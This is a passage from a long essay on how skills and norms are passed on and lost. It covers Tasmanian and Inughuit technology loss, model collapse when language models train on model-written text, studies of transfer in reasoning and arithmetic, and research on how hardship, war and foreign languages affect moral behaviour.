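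The most damaging criticism of the Tasmanian case comes from Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They point out that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that making one was easy: crack a long bone and rub the broken end on something rough. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters and learning a large body of songs and stories, all of which are harder. If they could sustain those, a shortage of skilled models is a poor explanation for the end of bone points. (The two sides don't even agree about the boats. Vaesen and colleagues list seaworthy bark canoes among the difficult things Tasmanians made, while Henrich describes crude rafts that swimmers had to pull along.)

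Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Field studies suggest that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where learners copy only a parent, or copy whatever is most common, population size has no consistent effect on skill. Henrich had anticipated part of this objection and calculated that some learning from parents would slow the change without moving the break-even point. But in that calculation, learners who copy a parent lose no skill on average, which is odd because those who copy a master lose a lot. The model also leaves out practice. A group that has lost its best craftspeople can train for longer, and Vaesen and colleagues cite decades of research showing how much practice affects skill.

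Beyond Tasmania, they found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation for the complexity of a people's culture. Two found the predicted link, and six did not. One of the two used fisher-farmer groups in Oceania, and Read (2012) had already concluded that fishing data from Oceania do not support the model. Defenders of the model reply that this count leaves out evidence linking population size to rates of innovation and to the complexity of languages. Read and Andersson, in *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution*, accept that highly skilled people are more likely to turn up in a larger population, but deny that this drives cultural complexity. The arithmetic shows that a population could lose a hard skill simply by being small, but Tasmania is weak evidence that this has happened.

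### The Inughuit

A better-documented loss occurred among the Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of northwest Greenland. *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018) describes how the Inughuit's ancestors brought kayaks and dog sledges into the region in the Middle Ages. The Inughuit were isolated from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth, and when a British expedition under John Ross met them in 1818, he noted that they believed they were alone in the universe. They no longer had kayaks, bows and arrows, or the fishing spears their relatives elsewhere used. An American explorer counted 140 of them in the 1850s.

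In the early 1860s about sixteen people from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada, reached the Inughuit. Their leader, Qillarsuaq, had set out some twenty years earlier, apparently after a killing, according to *Living in an oasis*, a study of the region's history. One of the newcomers told the explorer Knud Rasmussen in 1903 that they had taught the Inughuit to build kayaks, shoot reindeer with bows, spear salmon and build snow houses with long entrance tunnels. The newcomers adopted the Inughuit sledge, which was better than their own.

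The reindeer and salmon were plentiful, but the Inughuit had been unable to make much use of either, so it is hard to say that they had given up equipment they no longer needed. The loss also seems to have happened quickly. Walls, Knudsen and Larsen (2015), in *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century*, dated pieces of antler from a kayak found to the north of the Inughuit and concluded that people in the area had gone on using kayaks until shortly before the colonial period. The cause is less clear. Foreigners probably brought epidemics later in the nineteenth century, but LeMoine and Darwent (2016), in *Development of Polar Inughuit Culture in the Smith Sound Region*, place the loss of kayaks and bows before the first contact with Europeans. Possible causes include an earlier epidemic and a slow loss of skills in a tiny, isolated population, as in Henrich's model.

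Sixteen visitors were enough to bring the kayak back, so although the Inughuit had lost know-how, they had evidently kept their ability to learn from other people. Heyes makes the more alarming suggestion that people could lose that ability too. Neither this case nor the Tasmanian record points to such a loss.

### Models trained on the output of models

Language models have something like generations too, because developers train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote. Some of that text comes from the web, and developers produce some of it on purpose. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tested an extreme case of this. They fine-tuned a small model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, fine-tuned the next model on that text, and so on. Given an opening passage about medieval church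 architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Sampling explains much of this loss. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain method of checking a proof, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If it writes 1,000 documents for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the method. In that case, neither the successor nor any later model in the chain has anything to learn it from. Rare material disappears first, and the output becomes steadily more uniform. Henrich considers a similar process in people, in which a skill dies out because too few learners happen to pick it up. People can reinvent a lost skill, but in the simplest mathematical versions of model collapse, lost material cannot return because no information enters the chain from outside.

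Real developers keep the human text from one generation to the next, which makes a great difference. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding the new data to it, so that the human text remains but becomes an ever smaller share of the total. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations when data are replaced, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its original level when they accumulate. They found the same contrast in small language models trained on children's stories.

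Selection also helps. The experiment that ended in jackrabbits passed on whatever each model wrote, whereas people in a village can copy the best person. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) showed that checking model-written examples and discarding bad ones can prevent the decline, even when the checker is imperfect. A developer can imitate the selective copying Henrich describes by letting a model make many attempts and training its successor on the best. This requires a way to recognise the best attempts, which is much easier for sums than for judgements about fairness.

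Whether a mixture of human and model text is harmless depends partly on what counts as collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, proves that for some simple models, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop performance from improving as the training set grows. This is much milder than a model's output degrading into nonsense. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third web text rephrased by a model and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given level of performance five to ten times faster than ordinary web text alone. Textbook-style material written from scratch by a model did worse, and mixtures containing it showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. The study covered only one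 generation of training, so it can't show what would build up over many generations.

These studies mostly measure how well a model predicts text or performs a narrow task, and don't track whether a norm survives. Text from models trained to reason could as easily spread the habit of checking as erode it, because these models write out their checks far more often than mathematicians publish theirs. Gandhi and colleagues found the habit to be rare in mathematical text written by people, which might otherwise make it vulnerable.

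### A skill that has already been learned

In Henrich's model, a single number represents each person's skill, such as how straight an arrow they can make, and affects what the next generation learns. The equations have no term for an unfamiliar kind of wood, so the model can't predict whether a skilled arrow-maker could work with one. The Baffin Islanders offer slight evidence that inherited skills can carry over to a new place, since what they had learned at home still worked after a journey of many years to another coast. But both coasts were Arctic, and the story that reached Rasmussen was about the people who succeeded.

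The chains of models have the same limitation. Training a ninth model on bad text doesn't change the first, and a saved copy of the first can still write about church towers. The chains don't show how that first model would handle a question unlike any in its training, or whether it would follow a norm that it can state.

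## Tests of whether people's learned reasoning transfers to unfamiliar problems

The best-known test of whether people can reason about unfamiliar problems dates from the early 1930s, when the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria took a team to villages and nomad camps in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia. Schools and collective farms were just arriving there, so some people had taken a short course or two while their neighbours could not read. Luria's *Cultural Differences in Thinking* describes how the researchers held long conversations in tea houses and around campfires, and gradually introduced problems that resembled local riddles.

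Some of these were syllogisms, in which people are given two premises and must work out what follows. One kind used familiar material, cotton, in an unfamiliar place, England. The researchers said that cotton grows well where it is hot and dry and that England is cold and damp, then asked whether cotton can grow there. The other kind used entirely unfamiliar material. The researchers said that bears in the snowy far north are always white and that Novaya Zemlya is in that region, then asked what colour its bears were.

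Illiterate people in remote villages often declined to answer even the cotton question, because they had never been to England. After a long discussion, some agreed that, going by the researcher's words, cotton could not grow there. Almost all refused to answer the question about bears. One 37-year-old villager said there were different sorts of bears and he had only seen a black one. When the researcher asked again about the bears of Novaya Zemlya, the villager answered, "We always speak only of what we see." He added that a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear and told people about it could be believed. A young Uzbek who was listening then gave the expected answer. People with some education gave it immediately.

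Luria's chapter gives no percentages, but Mercier (2011), in *On the Universality of Argumentative Reasoning*, cites some from Luria's fuller account. Fewer than 30% of the unschooled peasants drew the conclusion about the bears, while younger people who had just started school solved all such problems correctly. In the 1970s, Sylvia Scribner, Michael Cole and others found much the same contrast in Africa and Central America.

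### Three readings of the white bears

Luria thought the villagers reasoned excellently about matters they knew, but had not acquired the syllogism as a way of reasoning beyond them. In his view, they mistrusted premises from outside their experience and did not accept them as general truths, so they treated the problem as a set of unrelated statements. He had some evidence for this. Many people could not repeat a syllogism correctly, and one person turned a problem about gold and rust into two separate questions. A less careful reading is that the villagers lacked logic. The French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl had already described the thinking of such peoples as "prelogical".

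A second reading is that they could draw the conclusion but refused to rely on a premise nobody had verified. This fits the 37-year-old well. He said that cotton would not grow in England if it was cold there, which is a sound conditional inference, and in the question about bears he objected only to the source of the information. He was following the norm of admitting what one does not know, which people usually admire in a witness.

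The third possibility is that they didn't know the school convention of treating whatever the teacher says as true until the question is over. Mercier points out that this is a strange thing to do outside school, where it risks making a person look gullible. He adds that in Indian Buddhist logic, and in the Chinese tradition that grew out of it, an argument from false premises counted as invalid. That fits Dutilh Novaes's view that setting belief aside is a specialised product of Greek debate.

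Mercier's main evidence against a lack of logic comes from Scribner, who recorded how Maya and Vai participants justified their answers. Some appealed to experience, saying for instance that they did not know the man in the question. Others used only the premises the experimenter had given them, often beginning with "if you say". Fewer than 2% of the wrong answers had this second kind of justification. If 100 people answered, 60 of them wrongly, and 30 argued from the premises, at most one of those 30 would have been wrong. People who accepted the premises almost always reached the right conclusion, but typically fewer than a third accepted them.

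This evidence is impressive, but it doesn't fully separate unwillingness from inability, because people chose their own justifications, and someone who could not follow the argument may have fallen back on experience. Experiments that change the situation are more informative. Paul Harris and colleagues found that illiterate adults in Recife, Brazil, were more willing to reason from unfamiliar premises, and even from premises that contradicted their experience, when the story took place on another planet. Children as young as four responded similarly to imaginary settings. Cole's team also reported that groups had no difficulty with the syllogisms that individuals found hard. Mercier has a stake in this conclusion, since his theory implies that reasoning should be universal, but the evidence still makes a general inability to reason logically very unlikely.

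Refusal and ignorance of the convention are harder to tell apart, and both probably occurred. The 37-year-old heard several times what the researcher wanted and still would not give it, whereas the people who came round on the cotton question seem to have learned the convention as they talked. Neither case clearly shows someone who had a skill but was unable to use it. Schooling seems mainly to have changed what people considered a sensible basis for an answer, as with the hatchet, log, hammer and saw that Luria also used.

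### Arithmetic in the market and at school

*Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, by Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, describes a clearer case of transfer failure among children who work in Indian markets. Between 2015 and 2024, the researchers surveyed 1,436 children who sold goods in Kolkata and Delhi, most of whom also went to school. For comparison, they surveyed 471 children from nearby schools who had no experience of selling.

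Undercover buyers asked each young seller for unusual quantities of two goods, such as 800 g of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kg of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram. The child had to work out 16 rupees for the potatoes and 21 for the onions, a total of 37, and give change from a 200-rupee note. In both Kolkata and Delhi, at least 95% got each of three such sales right by the second try, nearly always in their heads. The same children then took a standard Indian school test. Only 32% in Kolkata and 15% in Delhi could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number, and only about half could do two-digit subtraction. Hearing similar sums read aloud did not help.

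The Delhi results, as percentages of correct answers, show how the two groups compared:

| Task | Conditions | Working children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sales of two goods | Real market for sellers; pretend market for schoolchildren, with paper and no time limit | 96, 99, 97 | 63, 51, 69 |
| Five imagined sales (average) | Paper allowed | 76 | 96 |
| Written subtraction | Paper allowed | 51 | 76 |
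| Written division | Paper allowed | 15 | 56 |
| One sale of two goods, in a later survey | Real market for sellers; pretend market for schoolchildren, with no paper and a four-minute limit | 85 | 10 |
| Spoken subtraction and division | Paper allowed | 45 | 59 |
| Market word problem, first try | No paper | 36 | 1 |
| Market word problem, after a hint | No paper | 50 | 5 |

The researchers designed the word problem to be fair to both groups. A boy called Vishal goes to market with 200 rupees and buys 450 g of peas at 100 rupees a kilogram and 200 g of tomatoes at 90 rupees a kilogram. How much money does he have left? The peas cost 45 rupees and the tomatoes 18, so the answer is 137. Sellers do this sort of calculation every day, and schoolchildren often see problems written this way. Yet over a third of the working children solved it on the first try, compared with only 1% of the schoolchildren.

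That 1% understates what the schoolchildren knew. With paper and unlimited time, they got 96% of the imagined sales right, so they could evidently tell which operations a sale requires. They lacked a method quick and simple enough to use in their heads. On average, each child's scrap paper contained 102 numbers and 22 operations. Some worked out 24 × 8 by writing down eight 24s and adding them, and 17% relied heavily on tally marks or similar kinds of counting. The working children often split numbers into easier pieces, for example by turning 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 plus another 43. The title's claim that skills do not transfer is therefore too strong for the schoolchildren, who could apply what they knew to sales, though too slowly to be of use to a customer.

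The working children's difficulties look more like a true transfer failure. Banerjee and colleagues gave them imagined sales that were progressively less like those at their own stalls. The children got 96% right with their own goods at their own prices and 88% at a new price. This fell to 69% when there was a second, unfamiliar item, and to 61% for two goods sold in unfamiliar units, such as by the piece instead of by the kilogram. The share of children using paper rose from 4% for their own goods to 41% for the least familiar sales and 58% for school-style sums. The researchers argue that a problem that looks like schoolwork leads children to use school methods they have never mastered, although they have a better method of their own.

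Some of the gap has simpler causes. Sellers add, subtract and multiply but seldom do long division, so the very low division scores may partly reflect lack of practice. In Delhi, the researchers also accepted shopkeepers' rounding, so 30 or 40 rupees counted as correct when the exact price was 35.5. On spoken addition and multiplication problems that used the same numbers, working children got 72% right with a concrete setting and 64% without one, a much smaller difference. Subtraction gives the best evidence of a gap, because nearly all these children could give correct change, but only about half passed the written subtraction test.

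The researchers tested several other explanations:

- **Memory.** The buyers asked for unusual amounts, so children could not rely on prices they had memorised.
- **Help.** In Delhi, one child used a calculator and 2% got help from someone at the stall.
- **Stakes.** Paying working children 10 rupees for each correct answer made no difference to their school-test results. Offering schoolchildren gifts made no significant difference either.
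- **Stress.** Some working children heard encouraging remarks, some did market problems first to put them at ease, and some had both. All three groups reported less stress than the children who had neither, but did no better at subtraction. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reductions in stress were small and only one was statistically significant.

Working children's scores on abstract sums also stayed about the same when they were given the hint to think of the sums in market terms. Those still at school did almost twice as well on abstract sums as those who had left, but no better on the problem about Vishal. The children weren't randomly assigned to markets or schools, and in the first Delhi comparison the schoolchildren were about a grade ahead. But differences between the groups can't explain why the same child could give change at a stall and then fail a subtraction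 test.

### Teaching a general rule

Psychologists have had better results when they taught people a general rule and then tested them on everyday problems. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) used the law of large numbers, under which a larger random sample is more likely to resemble the population it comes from. They assigned 347 adults and high-school students in New Jersey to different kinds of training. Some read a short explanation and watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn in which 70% were blue. Some read three worked examples from everyday life, and others did both, which took about 25 minutes.

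Everyone then commented on 18 everyday situations, 15 of which the law of large numbers applied to. In one, a man plays two slot machines for a few minutes and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. Without training, people used a statistical idea in 42% of their answers to these 15. This rose to 56% with the rule alone, 54% with the examples alone and 64% with both. People who saw only a one-sentence statement of the law and a brief example used a statistical idea in 44% of their answers, so a simple reminder was not enough to produce these gains. Trained people also used the idea correctly more often.

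All the worked examples concerned things one can measure, such as sports results, but people improved just as much on gambling problems and on matters of taste, such as choosing a college. They were still much less likely to think of statistics on matters of taste, where 33% of answers across all the groups were statistical, compared with 75% for gambling problems. When they did think of statistics, they applied it about equally well to both, so the difficulty was mainly in noticing that it was relevant.

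Another experiment shows how much a cue that chance is involved can matter. Students who had never taken statistics had to explain why a traveller who has a superb first meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed when he goes back. Only 5% suggested that the first meal might have been lucky. When the story had the diner choose dishes by dropping a pencil on a menu he couldn't read, 50% did.

Fong and colleagues also tested people outside the classroom. They telephoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course, half in the first week of term and half in the last, and said they were surveying students' opinions on sports. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse the following season. A good statistical answer is that prize-winning seasons tend to be partly luck. At the start of term 16% gave such an answer, and at the end 37% did. Answers to a question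 about batting averages also improved, but answers to two other questions did not, and the researchers could not explain why.

These are real examples of transfer, but they have limits. The laboratory tests came straight after the training, and the researchers chose problems that some untrained people already approach statistically. A little training also led some people to overuse the rule. On three of the seven problems that could reveal this, about 16% of trained people wrongly dismissed a large sample as too small, or made a similar mistake, compared with about 10% of untrained people.

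In *Teaching reasoning*, Nisbett, Fong and colleagues (1987) argued from such research that psychologists had been too pessimistic, and that even brief training in a rule can improve everyday reasoning. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett reported large effects from graduate training in psychology and medicine, although years of such training involve much more than learning a rule.

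Formal logic has proved harder to teach. In related experiments, lessons in its rules did not improve people's reasoning, even immediately afterwards. Lessons about permissions and obligations did, and the improvement was still there a week or two later. This fits the finding that people are far better at checking a rule about under-age drinking than a rule with the same logical form stated in terms of P and Q.

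### The dispute over far transfer

These results seem to conflict with a large body of research on *far transfer*, in which learning in one field improves performance in a distant one. Near transfer is uncontroversial. Someone who can drive a car, for instance, needs little extra teaching to drive a truck. But researchers are still divided about far transfer, as Gilbert and Kim (2026) describe in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*. Some studies and meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, report benefits from learning music or computer programming. However, two meta-analyses of music lessons found no significant effect on other mental abilities after accounting for study quality. Another found that training in executive function, which includes self-control and switching between tasks, greatly improved performance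 on similar tasks but not on distant ones. In 2019 Sala and colleagues called the failure of trained skills to generalise "an invariant of human cognition".

One of the better recent counterexamples is a trial in 30 American schools. Some pupils followed a reading programme based on science and social studies from first to third grade, while others had it only in third grade. The pupils who had it for all three years read better, and they also did better on a state mathematics test 14 months after the programme ended. Gilbert and Kim estimate that about half of the gain in mathematics came through better reading.

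The extent of this transfer is debatable. The mathematics test consisted mostly of word problems, so children who read better could understand more of the questions. That would be a useful application of reading, but it wouldn't mean the programme had improved their mathematical thinking. The other half of the gain remains unexplained.

The optimists and the sceptics may also be discussing different kinds of transfer. The sceptics' best evidence comes from attempts to strengthen a general capacity, for example through music lessons, in the hope that unrelated abilities will improve. Fong and colleagues taught a specific rule and tested people on problems to which it applied. A reasoning norm such as "ask how big the sample was" is much more like that rule than like music lessons, so the poor record of far transfer doesn't show that people can use reasoning norms only in the subjects where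 they learned them. However, the market children often failed to apply their skill even to problems similar to those they could already solve.

### Better wheels without better understanding

People can also inherit a working method without knowing why it works. In an experiment in Lille, France, 140 students worked with a wheel that rolled down a sloping one-metre track and had a weight on each of its four spokes that they could slide in or out. Each student had five tries at making the wheel go faster, then passed their last two designs and the results to the next person in a chain of five. There were 14 chains of this kind.

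The wheel's speed depends on two properties. It is easier to set spinning when its weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start when it is unbalanced by having the top weight or the downhill one further out. After their tries, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

The average speed of students' final wheels rose from about 124 metres an hour in the first generation to 146 in the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. That cut the time to travel the metre from roughly 29 seconds to 25. The average score on predictions about wheels the students had not tried hardly changed, at 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth.

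In another 14 chains, each student could also pass on a written theory. The theories made no clear difference to the speed of the wheels, but they did affect what people tried and learned. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about keeping the weights close to the axle and 17 received one about balance. Only six received a theory that covered both, and 18 got something irrelevant. Students with a theory about one factor understood that factor better, and the other factor worse, than students with no theory.

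The likely reason is that the theory narrowed their experiments. Students who had read that the weights should be near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they had little chance to see how unbalanced ones performed. Students without a theory who happened to build only balanced wheels showed the same partial understanding.

### What helps a skill transfer

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from teaching explicit rules. Fong and colleagues assigned people to training at random, and those who learned only the abstract rule improved on every type of problem. But learning a rule isn't enough. The Delhi schoolchildren had learned rules for multiplication, yet many still fell back on counting, and lessons in formal logic did little. A rule seems to transfer best when people can carry it out easily and already grasp it intuitively, as most people do with the idea that one lucky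 result proves little.

The case for varied examples is plausible but less secure. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that sellers develop flexible methods because goods and prices keep changing, but they did not compare children whose prices changed often with children whose prices did not. The students who tried a wider range of wheels had a more balanced understanding, but they chose their own designs, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. In a second experiment by Fong and colleagues, people whose examples all came from one broad type of problem improved about as much on the other types as on that one. Each type was so broad that its examples already differed a good deal, so this result may not mean that variety is unnecessary.

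Understanding causes has the least direct support, though one would most expect it to matter when conditions change. The wheel experiment shows that a group can improve a design without understanding why it works, and that a partial explanation can be limiting. Only six students inherited a full theory, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a good explanation would do. It also didn't include a changed task afterwards. A better test would give the last student in each chain a steeper track or a wheel with six spokes, and measure whether those who understood the old wheel adapted faster than those who had only copied it.

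## How people's moral norms hold up when circumstances change

Someone who can't solve an unfamiliar problem usually wants to solve it, but people can break a moral norm they still endorse. For example, hunger or danger could stop people sharing while they go on saying that everyone should share. A study that measures only one of Heyes's three behaviours (compliance, enforcement and comment) may miss what happens to the other two.

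### The Ik

The best-known claim that hardship can destroy a people's morality concerns the Ik, who live in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull did fieldwork there between 1964 and 1967, and in *The Mountain People* (1972) he called the Ik unfriendly, uncharitable and loveless. According to the magazine SAPIENS, he reported that young children were left to starve and that people snatched food from the elderly. Turnbull thought scarcity had produced a culture of selfishness, and he proposed ending that culture by rounding up the Ik and moving them to distant parts of Uganda in groups of about ten, without regard to family ties. Many readers accepted his account, and Richard Dawkins used the Ik as an example of how much human cultures differ.

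Turnbull visited during a severe famine in 1965 and 1966, which killed several of the children and old people he knew. The linguist Bernd Heine, who spent two months with the Ik in 1983, found many errors in Turnbull's book and sometimes felt that he was dealing with a different people. *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues, 2020) reports a longer study, which Townsend began in 2016.

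The researchers observed how people shared in daily life and also had 120 adults from 18 villages play a *dictator game*. In this game, one player receives some money and can give any part of it to an anonymous person, who has no say in the matter. Each player got twenty coins worth about a day's wage. There were four versions, with 30 players in each:

- In the plain version, the recipient was simply another member of the community.
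- In the second, the recipient was someone in need, who might be old and hungry.
- The third began with questions about earth spirits, which many Ik believe bring trouble to people who don't share.
- The fourth combined the needy recipient with the questions about spirits.

Players of the plain version gave away 23% of their money on average. When the recipient was described as needy, they gave 28%, a figure that Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2021) corrected from 25%. Mentioning only need or only spirits made no statistically significant difference, but players gave significantly more when the researchers mentioned both. The average across all four versions was about 30%, although the most common gift was nothing.

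In 17 comparable studies of other societies, players gave 35% on average. From these, Townsend and colleagues calculated that the average in another society should fall between 19% and 52%. The Ik's 23% is near the bottom of this range, but the range is so wide that only a remarkably stingy group would fall below it. The game may also be a poor guide to everyday generosity. The Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa give relatively little in dictator games but share constantly in ordinary life. The Ik have little cash and need it for things like medical treatment, whereas they customarily share things like food and housing.

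The fieldwork is more persuasive than the game. Townsend saw Ik households share food, water, beer and clothing throughout the year. People told her that sharing matters most in the dry "hunger season", when their fields produce nothing. One man said that someone who keeps a whole granary to himself will still run out of food, and then nobody will help him. The Ik had also permanently taken in a widow and her baby daughter from the Turkana, a neighbouring people who often attack the Ik.

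A study made fifty years later can't show how the Ik behaved in 1966, and Townsend and colleagues accept that Turnbull may have described much of what he saw accurately. Their case against his explanation is stronger. If scarcity had given the Ik a lasting culture of selfishness, it should still be visible among people who run short of food every year and who went through another famine and a cholera epidemic in 1981.

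Their own explanation is that starving people became physically unable to cooperate. They point out that some people ate human flesh during the Irish Potato Famine, yet nobody calls Irish culture cannibalistic. Exhaustion could explain why people with no food or strength stopped helping others, but it is a less convincing explanation for snatching food from the old, which takes some strength. If those reports are true, some of the Ik broke a norm they were still able to keep.

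### Cooperation after war

Researchers have studied the effects of war on many more people. Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016), in *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, reanalysed 16 studies that mostly compared people who had experienced more or less violence in the same war. A study might, for example, compare households that lost a member with neighbours who did not. In games that involved sharing, trust or fairness, people with more exposure to violence behaved more cooperatively, by about 0.17 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average, and an effect of this size is small.)

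The effect was about 0.25 standard deviations when the other player came from the same village, class or ethnic group, but only 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero, when the other player was an outsider. The figure for outsiders comes from four estimates, compared with twelve for the in-group.

Individual studies show the same pattern. In Sierra Leone, people who had experienced violence eight years earlier were 23 percentage points less selfish than others towards someone from their own village, but not towards someone from a distant one. Young street footballers there who had seen more of the war were more generous to their teammates but not to their opponents, and they received more yellow and red cards. In Tajikistan, where the civil war often set neighbours against each other, people who had experienced violence trusted anonymous fellow villagers less, perhaps because any of them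 might have been on the other side.

A much larger review, Barceló's (2025) *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence*, combined 172 studies from more than 50 countries and found that exposure to wartime violence had no reliable effect on altruism or on trust in people generally. Exposure did make people more hostile to their former enemies and more attached to their own side. Most of these effects were between 0.05 and 0.12 standard deviations, and they showed little sign of fading with time. They also mostly held up in the studies best able to separate cause from coincidence. The lack of a reliable effect on altruism counts against the idea that war makes people kinder in general. It doesn't overturn the earlier finding about people's own groups, because Barceló's measure of altruism combines gifts to many kinds of recipient.

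The two reviews also score some of the same behaviour in opposite ways. In an *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Bauer and colleagues count refusing an unfair offer as cooperative, because the player gives up money to punish unfairness. Barceló counts accepting unequal offers as a sign of what he calls normative prosociality. People exposed to violence scored slightly lower on his measure in the ten available studies, but part of this difference may reflect stricter enforcement of a fairness norm. In a small study in Israel, older people became temporarily more willing to punish uncooperative players during the 2006 war with Hezbollah, which fits this reading.

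None of these studies could assign people to suffer violence at random. Attackers may single out prominent families who were already active in their communities, and people who remember violence vividly may differ from those who don't. The researchers tried to adjust for such differences but could not rule them out. *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?* reduces the problem by studying a natural experiment among Turkish conscripts, in which circumstances outside the men's control affected who saw combat. It found little evidence that combat made men more cooperative, but it did find more animosity towards minorities and more opposition to peaceful ways of settling conflicts.

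### Does inclusive morality depend on safety?

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell have a theory that would explain why danger narrows people's concern for others. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they ask how moralities that favour the group could have given way to *inclusive* ones, which extend full moral concern to foreigners, other races and, to some degree, animals. Some evolutionary thinkers had concluded that human nature strictly limits such concern, because evolution favoured people who cooperated within their group and competed with outsiders.

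Buchanan and Powell reply that evolution more plausibly produced a flexible response to strangers. They compare it to water fleas, which grow protective spines only when they detect chemical traces of predators. For early humans, strangers could bring disease, violence and competition for food, and there were few institutions for dealing with them peacefully. Early humans would have benefited from being suspicious of outsiders where these dangers were common and more open where they were rare. Modern medicine, prosperity, trade and the rule of law have made the dangers much rarer in some places, which allows inclusive norms to spread. Inclusive morality therefore depends on favorable conditions, and it is likely to recede when people feel threatened, even if a politician has invented the threat.

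*War exposure, altruism and the recalibration of welfare tradeoffs* describes a study of 1,521 refugees from Syria and Iraq. The refugees were less altruistic towards outsiders, men and the young, the groups they associated with threat, and exposure to war increased this bias.

Barceló found that victims of war became more hostile to the groups they had fought, but not reliably less tolerant of immigrants and other minorities who had no part in the conflict. Some studies even found victims more willing to support refugees. The theory that danger switches people to a generally exclusive morality predicts instead that victims should become harsher towards outsiders of every kind. This mismatch seems the most serious objection to the theory, because the findings could be explained much more simply by people learning who attacked them and distrusting that group afterwards, without an evolved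 response to danger in general.

Buchanan and Powell could answer that the response depends mainly on conditions in childhood, or that a single war is a poor substitute for the lasting insecurity they have in mind. Both answers are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test with the available evidence. The historical evidence is also ambiguous. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, three years after the deadliest war in history. A defender of the theory could say that this required peace and new institutions, while a critic could say that the war itself persuaded people that inclusive norms were needed.

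### Moral dilemmas in a foreign language

People's moral judgements can also shift when they are not hungry or in danger, for example when they read a dilemma in a foreign language. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) asked people to imagine that a small train is about to kill five people. The only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path, which will kill him. The first experiment had 317 participants in the United States, Korea, France and Israel. Of those who read the dilemma in their native language, 20% chose to push him, compared with 33% of those who read it in a foreign language. In the second experiment, with 725 native speakers of Spanish or English, the figures were 18% and 44%.

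The second experiment included another version, in which people can save the five by switching the train to a track where it will kill one man. About as many people chose to switch the train in a foreign language (80%) as in their native one (81%). This makes it unlikely that people were guessing when they struggled with the language. For guessing to raise the footbridge figure from 18% to 44%, about four in five people would have had to choose at random. If as many had guessed about the switch, the share who chose to switch the train would have fallen to about 56%.

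Costa and colleagues also had evidence against two other explanations. The effect appeared both when Spanish speakers used English and when English speakers used Spanish, so it didn't depend on values that people connect with one of the languages. Among the participants who took a short test of logical reasoning, those using a foreign language did better than those using their own, which suggests they could understand the questions. In the second experiment, everyone in a classroom used the same language, so differences between classes may have contributed to its unusually large result.

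Later reviews suggest a real but smaller effect. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined 46 samples totalling 9,672 people in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*. They found an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations for dilemmas like the footbridge, where the harm is direct and personal. By the usual conversion, that would raise a rate of 20% to about 31%. They found no reliable effect overall for less personal dilemmas or everyday moral judgements. *Beyond Trolleyology* cites a meta-analysis with an even smaller effect, which also appeared only in personal dilemmas. Some attempts to replicate the effect have failed.

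Reviewers disagree about whether proficiency matters. In Costa and colleagues' second experiment, the rise was 32 percentage points among less proficient speakers and 20 among more proficient ones. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, also found that people who know the language better are less likely to sacrifice the one to save the five. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (2024), a review of 57 studies, reports that proficiency affects answers to personal dilemmas but rarely to impersonal ones. But Circi and Russo (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, found that the similarity between the two languages made a difference and proficiency did not.

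The cause is uncertain too. Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language weakens people's emotional reaction to pushing the man. However, *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable* cites experiments in which a foreign language reduced people's distress, but not in a way that accounted for the change in their judgements. It suggests that different reasons and norms come to mind in different languages. That would make sense if people learn prohibitions such as "don't hurt anyone" mostly in their first language, though these experiments don't test where the prohibitions came from. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026) adds that using a foreign language can make people less sensitive to social norms in some situations.

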